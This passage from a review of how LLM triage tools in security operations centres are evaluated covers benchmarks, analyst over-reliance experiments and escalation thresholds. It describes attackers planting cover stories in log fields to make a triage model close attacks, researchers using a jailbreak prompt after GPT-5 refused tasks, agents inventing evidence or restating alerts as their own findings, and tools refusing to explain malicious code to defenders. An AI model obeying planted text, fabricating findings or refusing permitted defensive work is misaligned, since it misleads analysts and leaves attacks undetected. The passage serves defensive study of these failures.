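The researchers designed their own system, AIDA, to correct these faults. An LLM called the Strategist requests searches. Ordinary software runs them and records whether each one returned records, returned nothing or failed. The Strategist must then propose a verdict and cite evidence for it. A second LLM, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. An LLM acting as Judge decides the case or orders more searches. The Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

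AIDA missed 7 attacks and raised 12 false alarms on the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. AIDA also reversed the usual pattern by making more tool calls before closing an alert (4.8 on average) than before escalating one (2.3).

The debate between the LLMs probably contributed little to the lower miss rate. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had the same recall as the full system, 92.6%, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other roles raised precision from 90.9% to 98.0%, though the overall improvement could have been due to chance. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, but all 31 were for harmless alerts that the Strategist had proposed escalating, so the changes recovered no missed attacks.

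That points to how the Strategist investigates. It is instructed to treat wrongly closing an attack as much worse than raising a false alarm, and to retry searches that return little, using other terms and times. It is also told that for scanning attacks, the alert's own text may be the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues did not test these instructions separately. A SOC could try similar ones on its existing tool before paying for a system with several agents.

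The instructions also suit the test data rather well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from someone scanning a website for hidden directories and weaknesses, and AIDA missed 3 of those. It missed 4 of the remaining 5, including one of the two alerts about an attacker gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to give a miss rate for attacks other than scanning, and the overall rate of 3.1% is a very poor guide to it. In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts (a 95% interval of about 76% to 99%).

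Results also varied with the model. AIDA running on the small open-weight Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of attacks. Precision would also fall where attacks are rare. AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts, so in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts and 20 attacks, it would catch 19 attacks and raise about 117 false alarms. Its precision would be 14%, compared with 95% in the test.

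### When the model receives the evidence

If poor searches cause many misses, models should do better when given the right file. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested this easier task. Its benchmark includes 135 network alerts, each supplied with a recording of the relevant traffic. On a subset of 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, GPT-5 recognised 48 of the attacks and all the false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all the attacks and 46 of the false alarms. Both did far better than GPT-4.1 did in ALERT-BENCH, but the models and alerts differ too, so the gap doesn't measure how much searching reduces accuracy.

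The other 35 alerts included only 5 attacks. GPT-5 missed one of them and still scored 97.1% accuracy. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 85.7%, the same score a tool would get by closing every alert.

Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models 25 longer investigations with 229 questions, covering network traffic, computer memory, malicious files, phishing and logs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per case but completed only 8 of the 25 cases without an error. GPT-5 averaged 81% and completed 5. Claude answered every question about an attacker's initial scanning correctly, but both models scored only 74% on questions about how attackers hid their activity.

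The models failed by giving up early, running out of turns or giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave up on about a quarter of the questions, and the smallest Llama model often repeated the same command until its turns ran out. Wrong answers were the main problem for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Common causes included faulty commands, shallow investigation, invented evidence and dependence on an earlier answer. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic got every later question about the PDF wrong. Several errors in an AI's incident report may therefore have the same cause, so a reviewer should look for the earliest one.

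The cases came from public training sites with published solutions, so the models may have seen the answers. The researchers rephrased the cases, renamed the files and tested some models on newer challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the newer challenges, compared with 69% on the main network tasks, and GPT-4o scored 37%, down from 51%. The models' ranking did not change, which the researchers take as a sign that memorisation had little influence. But the lower scores could mean that the newer tasks were harder or that memorisation had helped somewhat with the main ones. GPT-5's scores have another weakness, because it refused some tasks and the researchers then used a prompt designed to bypass its safety rules.

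Other tests make the task even easier by listing possible answers. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises Meta's CyberSOCEval for turning defenders' work into multiple-choice exams. Picking the right answer from a list doesn't show that a model would have thought of it during an alert.

### Investigating beyond the alert

A tool can reach the right verdict with very little investigation. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) use the term "alert parroting" for an agent restating the alert as if it were its own discovery. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and tested the company's own agent. They staged 794 cases in cloud accounts, based on 129 patterns from real incident records, and had security engineers list the findings that a thorough investigation should produce.

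The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, but found only 41.9% of the expected facts that went beyond the alert. A review that scored only its verdicts on attacks would rate it as nearly perfect, even though responders relying on its report might not know which data the attacker had reached. It also wrongly escalated 26.6% of harmless cases. The paper compares its recall with a range of 85–90% for experienced analysts, but that range comes from SOC operational data, which omits attacks that nobody noticed, so the analysts' true recall may well be lower.

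Blackard (2026) writes in the SANS research paper *From Alert to Evidence* that many AI tools can summarise an alert, but investigations usually need more than a static summary. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten staged break-ins and found that the models reliably identified the problems an alert pointed to but struggled to find other problems or complete the clean-up.

Threat hunting, or searching for attackers without an initial alert, appears harder still. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) introduced a test of this. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a run by the security vendor Simbian with 11 models and 105 attack procedures. The models received a briefing and a searchable database of real Windows telemetry. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious activity in every category of attacker behaviour,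 and none did. More structure may help, since *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) reports better results when models followed a set sequence of steps than when they reasoned freely.

### Telling a failed search from a misreading

These tests suggest a way to examine a miss. In another invented case, the account that runs a company's backups logs in to a file server at 03:05 from an office workstation, WS-114. The agent closes the alert, but the login is an attacker's. The agent's trace follows.

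| Agent's step | Result | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the account | A backup account that runs nightly at 03:00 | Correct |
| Lists the account's logins for 30 days | 30 from the backup server, and this one from WS-114 | The agent had a strong sign of misuse |
| Searches for alerts on WS-114 from 02:50 to 03:20 | No records | Starting at 02:40 returns a blocked password-stealing program at 02:47 |
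| Closes the alert as benign | "Routine backup. No other suspicious activity on the workstation." | The login history contradicts the first sentence, and the search was too narrow to support the second |

For each record that would have justified escalation, the reviewer checks whether it was in the SIEM at 03:05, whether any search covered it, and whether it was still in the model's input after trimming. The record of the blocked program was in the SIEM, but the search didn't cover it, so the agent never fetched it. The agent did fetch the login history, which reached the model, but misread it. Both failures contributed to the miss, and a reviewer who stopped at the empty search would not have found the misreading.

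Replays can show how much each cause mattered. Suppose the agent flags the original file in 2 of 20 runs, but flags it in 19 of 20 when the reviewer adds only the 02:47 record. A wider search would probably have prevented the miss. Next, the reviewer removes that record and moves the unusual login to the top of the input. If the agent flags this version in 17 runs, the model can use the login but tends to overlook it among the other events. *HIDBench* (2026) describes this problem with long lists of events and reports that accuracy improved when the model first had to pick out a small set of strong evidence. If the count stays near 2, the model or its instructions give the login too little weight, and a fixed rule that compares each login with the account's history may work better.

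An empty result also differs from a failed search. If the SIEM timed out and the log shows only "no results", the reviewer will wrongly blame the agent's choice of search when the software was at fault. ALERT-BENCH stores empty results and failed searches separately, and a SOC should do the same.

AIDA's only miss in its second scenario shows that more opinions cannot make up for a search that misses evidence. The Strategist searched for a web path that occurred only once in a long sweep of different paths, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge relied on the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

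### Text planted by an attacker

An attacker can also cause a misreading by planting text for the triage tool to read. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured this effect in a simulated company. Without planted text, the LLM removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31–44% of the attacks. It removed more attacks when fields that the attacker controlled contained cover stories, even though it had been instructed to treat every field as untrusted.

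Planted text may have influenced a verdict if the tool gave a reason supported only by text the attacker could have written. If the tool closed an alert because the activity was "approved maintenance", the reviewer checks the company's change records. If the phrase occurs only in a file name or a request, planted text is a likely cause. Repeating the replay with neutral text in place of the phrase shows whether the phrase swayed the verdict. A changed verdict doesn't prove intent, because an employee may have innocently given a file a misleading name.

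The safest defence in the simulation limited what the model could decide by using fixed rules to send the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. An attacker who adapted to this defence failed to hide any of the 7 attacks they targeted, but with so few attempts, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as about 35%.

### What recorded attacks leave out

Recorded data makes comparisons fair because every tool faces the same alerts, but it holds constant things that vary in a live SOC. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), for example, uses logs from a fictional company with eight simulated attacks based on known ones. Such data can show whether an agent can connect evidence across dozens of tables, but not whether it can account for a particular customer's payroll running on the last Thursday of the month, or how it would respond to an attacker who changes method after being blocked.

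An agent can also search later events unless the test freezes the logs at the time of each alert. The labels are imperfect too. In ALERT-BENCH, any alert that matched no labelled attack event counted as harmless, and 3 of the 225 attack alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested its systems on a simulated company with complete logs and a full record of which person used which device. The best complete system kept 61% of attacks there, but only 17% of attacks of types that the researchers had held back while tuning it. On a real login log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the study's systems found the test attackers only once within the allowed number of false alarms. The comparison is harsh because that log was a single source without identity records, but many SOCs have similar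 gaps.

### Agreement with analysts is not recall

Figures from deployments avoid these problems, but it is rarely known for certain which alerts were real attacks. SecurityBrief US quotes a claim by the vendor Simbian that its product, which adds other software to the models, reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites. The quoted claim gives no recall, and a tool that closed every alert in the earlier example would have been 99.8% accurate without catching any attack.

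In Help Net Security's product announcement *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, Stellar Cyber claims that its tool processed 138,475 alerts over 124 days of customer trials and reached the same verdict as analysts on 99.7% of them. The tool closed 64% as false alarms, escalated 15% as real and marked the rest as informational. The company calls the study independent, but the announcement names no outside investigator, and the data came from reports customers submitted at the end of their trials.

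A tool that closed every alert would have done worse, since analysts apparently agreed with most of the roughly 20,800 escalations. But analysts still disagreed with the tool on about 415 of the 138,475 alerts (0.3%), and the announcement does not give the number it escalated or the number it set aside. If all 415 were harmless alerts that the tool escalated, it wasted some time. If they were all attacks that it set aside, it would still have caught about 98% of the attacks analysts recognised. The 415 could nevertheless include every serious intrusion in the trials, because most alerts that count as "real" may be routine phishing.

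Measuring agreement also counts shared errors as successes. In the payroll case, the tool and the analyst both called the alert benign, so a study of this kind would record a match. Suppose the tool and the analysts both closed another 5,000 attack alerts, about 6% of the closures. If the 415 disagreements were also counted as misses, true recall would be 79%, while agreement would remain at 99.7%.

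To find shared errors, someone has to reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts that both sides closed. Even if a sample of 300 contained no attacks, up to about 1% of all the closed alerts could still be attacks, or nearly 900 of the 88,600 in these trials.

It is also unclear how many alerts the analysts judged for themselves. Examining all of them would take about 30,000 hours at the 13 minutes per ticket that Banstola and colleagues measured. Fuchs (2026) notes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. If some customers counted closures that no analyst had opened as agreement, the 99.7% partly reflects alerts that no analyst checked. And if analysts saw the tool's verdict before giving their own, it may have influenced some of them to agree.

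## Studies of analysts: when an AI output misleads

Deferring to a tool saves an analyst time when the tool is right. After a missed attack, reviewers need to establish whether the tool's output misled the analyst.

### Four tests for a misleading output

A reviewer can say that an output misled an analyst if all four of these statements hold:

1. The output was false, had no support in the evidence, or left out something decisive.
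2. The analyst saw it.
3. It changed what the analyst did.
4. A better output was possible on the same evidence.

In another invented case, a rule raises an alert at 18:12 on a Friday because a salesman's account has downloaded 2,300 files from a shared drive. The AI tool writes a four-sentence summary: the account downloaded the files in 15 minutes, they all belong to the sales team, where he works, he moves to another office on Monday, and his laptop shows no sign of malware. The analyst assumes that the salesman is copying his own work and closes the alert within 90 seconds. In fact, an intruder with the salesman's password took the files. The summary leaves out the intruder's login at 17:51, which came from a rented server abroad, on a device the account had never used.

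Every sentence in the summary is true. The laptop was clean because the intruder never touched it. To test whether the missing login was decisive, the reviewer gives five colleagues the original summary and five others the same summary with the login added. The reviewer doesn't tell any of them how the case ended. If all five escalate with the login and only one escalates without it, the omission probably mattered. If four escalate with the login and one without it, the evidence is weaker, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in five.

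The ticket system shows that the analyst opened the summary. If the analyst had closed the alert based on its title alone, the summary would have been just as poor, but it would not have misled anyone.

The third test is the hardest because nobody can rerun that Friday evening without the summary. The closest substitute is to give other colleagues the alert without the summary. If most of them look up recent logins, but few do when given the summary, the summary probably drew the analyst away from that check. If few look up the logins in either case, the analyst might well have closed the alert without any AI, and a better summary would solve only part of the problem.

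For the fourth test, the reviewer finds in the tool's record that it had retrieved the login. In 20 replays, 13 of the summaries mention the login, so the same model could have produced a better summary. If the SOC had never connected the tool to the login records, no summary could have included the login, but it could still have included a warning that logins were not covered.

### The two errors of automation bias

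*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment on reliance on machines. Students did a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was very reliable but sometimes missed an event or gave wrong advice, while the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Many of those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

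Researchers call these errors of omission and commission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines an error of commission as following incorrect advice, and an error of omission as missing a problem the aid did not flag. An analyst who isolates a healthy server because the tool called it infected makes an error of commission. The analyst in the download case made an error of omission, missing the logins because nothing in the summary pointed to them. Reviewers will find errors of commission more easily, since the incorrect statement is still in the record. To find an error of omission, they have to compare the summary with the evidence.

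The students in the 1999 study were not professionals, and the aid they used did not explain its output. An LLM can give reasons for its verdict and answer questions about it, which could make a mistake easier to spot or easier to believe.

### Analysts who received wrong verdicts

The most direct evidence comes from a Microsoft experiment reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and had them judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the verdict of Microsoft's triage agent with a short rationale. The third received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an agent was involved.

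The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. He made a wrong "not malicious" verdict by reversing the verdict on a real attack and adding the rationale for a similar harmless email. For instance, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 received the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one attack wrongly labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email wrongly labeled "malicious". The analysts who saw verdicts knew that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were right. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified attack earned four times as many points as a correctly cleared email.

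The table gives the share of analysts who reached the same verdict as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Without AI, 17% of analysts missed the attack that the agent had cleared. Among those who saw the agent's verdict, 46% missed it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts were professionals who knew the error rate and had a financial reason to be careful.

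The same deference helped when the agent was right. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, while analysts who saw its verdict flagged 14%. At the stated accuracy, 95 of every 100 "not malicious" verdicts would be correct. Analysts who saw those 100 verdicts would raise about 20 fewer false alarms and miss about 1.5 more attacks than analysts without AI. On these figures, deference does more good than harm unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a successful phishing attack can easily be worse than that.

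Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They spent more time on malicious emails, but the evidence from the agent's mistakes is weak. With groups of this size, the 6-point difference in agreement with wrong "malicious" verdicts is compatible with a true difference from about 13 points less agreement to 25 points more.

He also recommends letting the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts who review them mostly agree with it. This would save a lot of time, but 54% of the analysts who saw the wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught the attack, and they couldn't have done so if the agent had closed the email. A third option is to have analysts judge some of the cleared emails without seeing the verdict. In the group that worked without AI, 83% of analysts caught these attacks.

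The order of the emails may explain part of the 29-point gap. Analysts who saw verdicts received the emails marked "malicious" first, so they may have expected few attacks later. Comparing them with the group that had the same order but no verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of errors omits that group. Bono also works for the company that sells the agent, although a vendor would have little reason to exaggerate the result for wrongly cleared attacks.

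### Experience and confident wording

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied people who were not professional analysts. In one task, 34 people judged emails with help from Llama 2. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background judged network traffic with help from GPT-4. The traffic participants found 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with the assistant, which found 50% by itself. They always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

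In the email task, the odds that a participant followed the assistant's answer were almost five times as high when the answer was definite as when it was not. Some of the definite answers were wrong, and Tariq and colleagues found that confident errors led people to abandon correct answers.

Across both tasks, participants switched from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one in 28 cases and from a right answer to its wrong one in 8. They ignored correct advice in 14 cases. In the email task, 79% of the assistant's responses were correct and 9% were wrong, so participants had nearly nine times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. The counts therefore don't show that people trust AI too little.

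Evidence on experience is mixed. In Bono's experiment, analysts with at most one year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others, perhaps because junior staff handle reported emails every day. That figure does not measure how likely they were to believe a wrong verdict. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of people solving hacking puzzles, AI errors were more common among people who were new to AI (42%) than among experts (17%). Familiarity with the task and with AI may protect against different mistakes, so a senior analyst is not necessarily harder to mislead.

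Average results can hide the harm from wrong advice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, describes a Microsoft trial in which 149 novices were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the company's security assistant. If the assistant was usually right, the novices could have improved this much on average and still done much worse on the few cases where it was wrong, which are the cases reviewers mostly deal with.

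### Whether explanations help

Many vendors respond to concerns about trust by adding explanations to their tools' output. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

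*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared ways of presenting a recommendation to 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants identified 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only a confidence display, and 71% when they saw a short prose rationale. They identified 78% correctly when told what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats, and 82% with a confidence display and an optional rationale. Prose rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

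Rajhans does not report results for right and wrong recommendations separately, so these figures do not show which display best protects against a wrong one. If the AI was usually right, a display that led people to accept every recommendation would also have raised accuracy. Each participant judged only four alerts per display, and Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, calls the resulting guidelines preliminary. One guideline recommends prose rationales as the main explanation for junior staff, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that this group trusted them too much.

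Better evidence may take time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such displays affect analysts' decisions to escalate. The part of the review on caution covers the separate question of whether a tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Watching analysts at work

Researchers can plant a wrong answer in an experiment but generally not in a field study. Field studies can show how analysts work late in a long shift, which experiments cannot reproduce. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines ten months of analysts' queries. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* reports that the analysts worked at the security firm eSentire in Ireland and Canada and used GPT-4. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked what a command does, and 22% concerned writing or editing text.

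Analysts who make the final decisions themselves, as these did, can still be misled by an AI output. If an assistant describes a malicious command as a routine update, the analyst may rely on that description and make the wrong decision. According to the survey of research, 41% of the interactions were one-off. Some analysts may have had all they needed after one answer, and others may have checked it elsewhere. A reviewer can learn from chat logs what an analyst read, but has to match each chat to a ticket to see whether it changed the decision.

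In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise 50 closed incidents at Google and asked analysts to compare each summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. Analysts found that the AI summary lacked important details in 35% of the 211 comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. Several analysts judged the same summaries, so the share of summaries with these faults could be higher or lower.

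Some of the errors could easily mislead a later reader. One summary implied that malware had never run, when its first stage had run. Another said that a project's owner was improving security, although nobody had recorded that. For malware incidents, analysts found missing details in 62% of comparisons.

The instructions may explain some of the omissions. Google's prompt asked for two or three sentences and told the model to avoid technical words and dates. A summary that followed those rules could leave out a login that was suspicious because of its source and time. Since the model may not be the cause, a reviewer should read the instructions before recommending a different model. Human authors left things out too. In 41% of comparisons, analysts judged the AI summary more complete, often because it had details that the human one lacked.

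The summaries were much better when analysts edited the AI draft themselves. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. But they were choosing the better summary, so the figure does not show how many errors remained after editing. The editors had corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts, and several complained about the effort of checking. One valued writing summaries from scratch because it forced them to confirm that they had followed every lead. Kramer and colleagues used a model from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Editors would then have less to correct, but they could also be more likely to miss the remaining errors, because people tend to check less when they rarely find anything.

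Making evidence easier to check is a sensible response. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the agent added a screenshot of each lookup to its report, in the format analysts already used. The researchers concluded that ease of checking had the biggest effect on whether analysts adopted the tool. A screenshot can expose a false statement about a lookup, but it doesn't help when the agent never ran the lookup that was needed. In the download case, four screenshots supporting four true sentences might have made the analyst even more confident.

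### What practitioners report about themselves

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, who rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. They attributed it to limited expertise, growing familiarity, gradual acceptance, time pressure, fatigue and persuasive but wrong explanations. They also thought that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with a machine. A manager described how gradual acceptance might happen: the tool works well, someone skips a check because that is easier, and eventually nobody notices that the LLM is making the decisions.

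Much of the concern about over-reliance was expectation rather than experience, and the interviewers had themselves put it on the list of risks. But a few practitioners admitted that they did not always check LLM output. These admissions are fairly credible because they reflect poorly on the speaker. They show that practitioners in working SOCs sometimes skip checks, but not how often.

Another set of interviews helps with the first of the four tests. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) asked 15 practitioners from eight organisations what makes a good report on a security alert, and used the answers to design a checklist that an LLM can use to grade reports. The practitioners wanted a clear and persuasive conclusion, specific next steps in order of priority, the effect on the business, accurate facts with explicit assumptions, and local context such as the role of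 the affected machine.

These wishes can conflict. A persuasive conclusion helps a busy reader when it is right, but in the experiment by Tariq and colleagues, confident wording also made people follow wrong advice. Stating assumptions provides some protection. If the download summary had included "assumes that the user was at the keyboard", the analyst would have had an obvious reason to look at the logins. A human or LLM grader who reads only the report could still give the original summary a high mark for accuracy, because the summary doesn't mention the missing login.

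The largest survey is the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports that AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds of respondents at least once in the previous twelve months, and 9% more than twenty times. Sixty-three percent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives and confident but wrong output.

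Being misdirected is therefore a common experience, but the survey gives no error rate. Twenty misleading outputs a year would be about 0.4% of the total for someone who reads 20 outputs on each of 230 working days, but well over a third for someone who consults an AI tool once a week. The survey also doesn't measure the damage, since a wasted ten minutes and a missed intrusion both count as misdirection.

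People can report only the errors they noticed. The analyst in the download case would have answered "never" until the stolen files turned up. The third who reported no misdirection may include analysts with excellent tools, analysts who rarely use AI, and analysts who were misled without finding out. A SOC that checks AI output carefully could therefore report more misdirection than one that doesn't.

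People can also be wrong about their own habits. Before the hacking competition, participants said they expected to work with the AI step by step. Instead, they more often handed over whole tasks, and when the AI proposed next steps, they approved or ran them after a median of 14 seconds. Analysts may well be more careful, since a competition rewards speed and puts no real company at risk. But if an analyst says "I always check", a reviewer should still compare that with the searches and times in the ticket.

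### Output, display and time to check

Once an output has met the four tests, the reviewer still has to find out what to fix. The summary may have been poor, the screen may have hidden a good one, or the analyst may have had no time to check the summary.

A fault in the output remains even when the reader has plenty of time, so the reviewer tests for one by giving colleagues the tool's full text, with no deadline and no access to other records. If they still close the download alert, the text is inadequate. In the invented case, the tool's text fails this test because it never mentions the login.

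In a variant of this case, the full text mentions the login in its eleventh line, but the screen shows only the first four lines, under a green label that reads "likely benign". Colleagues who read the full text escalate the alert, while those who see the original screen close it. The display is then at fault, and a new model might not help, because the screen could still hide the line that mentions the login. Replaying the model cannot reveal this problem, so the reviewer needs a copy of the screen as the analyst saw it.

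Time is easier to measure. If a SOC expects each analyst to close 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has four minutes per alert. A full manual triage takes about 13 minutes, according to figures from Banstola and colleagues, so an analyst could fully check about 37 alerts and would have to accept the tool's output for many of the other 83. When managers set that target, they also decided how far analysts would rely on the tool. If colleagues catch the attack when they have 13 minutes but miss it when they have four, that would confirm that time was the problem.

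These faults often occur together. A weak summary does less damage when analysts have time to open the logs, and analysts who are short of time are less likely to miss the strange login when the summary puts it first. A reviewer who replays the incident, changing one condition at a time, may find that either change alone would have prevented the miss. It is then reasonable to start with the easier change.

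Some people object to the term "over-reliance" because it blames the person who relied on the tool. A vendor designs a tool to save time, a manager buys it for that reason and raises the workload, and after a breach the reviewers conclude that the analyst trusted the tool too much. The objection is strong. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that the causes of over-reliance include time pressure, fatigue and persuasive presentation, which depend largely on employers and vendors. Nearly half of the analysts in Bono's study missed an attack after seeing a wrong "not malicious" verdict, so an analyst who does the same at work is behaving much as trained colleagues would. Retraining only that analyst would leave those colleagues exposed to the same misleading output.

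The objection goes too far if it rules out all findings about individuals. Suppose the SOC's procedure required a login check for every large download, the check took 40 seconds, and colleagues with the same tool and workload did it on nine tickets out of ten. If this analyst had skipped it for months, the manager would have good reason to raise that with them. The SOC would still need to fix the summary, because even the careful colleagues skip the check on one ticket in ten.

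## Was the tool too cautious or not cautious enough?

The payroll tool was not cautious enough when it closed an alert about a real attack. It would be too cautious if it later refused to decode the attacker's script because the request looked dangerous. A recommendation to buy "a more cautious tool" could make such refusals more likely, because "cautious" covers at least four kinds of behaviour.

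| Kind of caution | Too cautious | Not cautious enough |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to escalate | Escalates the nightly backups | Closes a real attack |
| Readiness to say "uncertain" | Gives no verdict on half the queue | Gives a firm verdict on thin evidence |
| Restraint before disruptive action | Waits for approval while ransomware spreads | Isolates a critical server over a false alarm |
| Refusal of requests that look dangerous | Declines to explain malicious code to a defender | Writes attack code for an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account |

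These behaviours can affect one another. If a SOC automatically isolates a machine after every escalation, a tool that escalates more readily will also disconnect more healthy machines.

### The escalation rule

The right threshold for escalation depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack and C_f the cost of a needless investigation. C_m is the added loss from a miss, meaning the loss beyond what the same attack would have cost if the SOC had caught it. Escalating wastes C_f if the alert is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_f. Closing the alert has an expected cost of pC_m. Escalating is cheaper when

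pC_m > (1 − p)C_f

which rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a needless investigation costs $50 and a miss adds $100,000, the threshold is 50 / 100,050, or about 0.05%. The SOC should then investigate any alert with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attack, because 2,000 needless investigations cost the same as one miss.

Costs vary between machines, so a single threshold for the whole company is a compromise. If a miss on a test laptop adds only $5,000, the threshold for that laptop is about 1%. An alert with a 0.5% chance of being an attack would be worth investigating on the payroll server but not on the test laptop.

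The same formula applies to disruptive actions, with different costs. Suppose needlessly isolating the payroll server on payday costs $20,000, and isolating it during a real attack saves $100,000. The tool should then isolate the server only if the probability of attack exceeds about 17%. An alert at 1% should go to an analyst while the server stays connected. If isolating the clerk's laptop costs only $200, the threshold is 0.2%. These thresholds rise if an analyst can respond within minutes, because immediate isolation then prevents less damage.

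A model's training can also set a threshold implicitly. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the researcher trained a small triage model by rewarding its verdicts. If an alert was harmless, the model gained 1 point for closing it and nothing for sending it to review. If the alert was an attack, the model lost 1 point for closing it and gained half a point for sending it to review. Reviewing a harmless alert scored 1 point less than closing it, and closing an attack scored 1.5 points less than reviewing it, so the threshold for review was 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. A model that learned these incentives perfectly would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

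Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards it wrongly closed 43% to 86%, depending on the training run. The paper suggests that the reward explains the change, but its experiments could not test this directly, and two runs with a five-fold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. A reviewer who finds that a vendor's model closes too many alerts should still ask how the vendor scored the model's verdicts in training.

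### Limited staff time, and what one miss can prove

The formula assumes that the SOC can always buy another investigation for $50, but analysts' time is limited. Suppose 3,000 alerts in a week exceed the 0.05% threshold and the analysts can check 500. They should investigate the 500 most likely to be attacks. If the least likely of these has a 1% chance of being an attack, the working threshold is 1%, twenty times the original.

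An investigation now has a second cost, because it takes time that another alert could have had. If λ is the value of that time, the rule becomes

p > (C_f + λ) / (C_f + C_m).

The best alert left unchecked also has a probability close to 1%. Checking it would prevent an expected loss of $1,000 at an expected cost of about $50, so λ is about $950. If the cost estimates are realistic, the SOC is skipping checks that would save far more than they cost, and hiring another analyst may be more useful than buying a new model.

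The shortage becomes worse as a company grows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* allowed its systems ten false alarms a day in a simulated company. When the number of people and traffic volume grew tenfold with the same allowance, one system's recall fell from 62% to 32%. The software could easily process the additional events, but there was far more harmless activity to draw the analysts' attention away from each attack.

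Even a well-chosen threshold will miss some attacks. Suppose the payroll alert had a 0.03% chance of being an attack, given the evidence available at 02:21. Closing it was correct under the 0.05% rule. Among 10,000 such alerts, about three would be attacks, and investigating all 10,000 would cost about $500,000 and save about $300,000. A reviewer who sees only the three attacks will want to lower the threshold, but that ignores the 9,997 investigations that would have found nothing.

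A larger number of misses can show that the estimates were wrong. If the SOC was right to expect three attacks among those 10,000 alerts, there was only about a 0.1% chance of finding ten or more. One incident can also show that the company underestimated the damage. If a typical miss would cost $2 million, the threshold should fall to 0.0025%. But the reviewer needs to estimate the cost of a typical miss, and the attacks that lead to a review are usually among the most expensive.

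### A weak tool or a badly placed threshold

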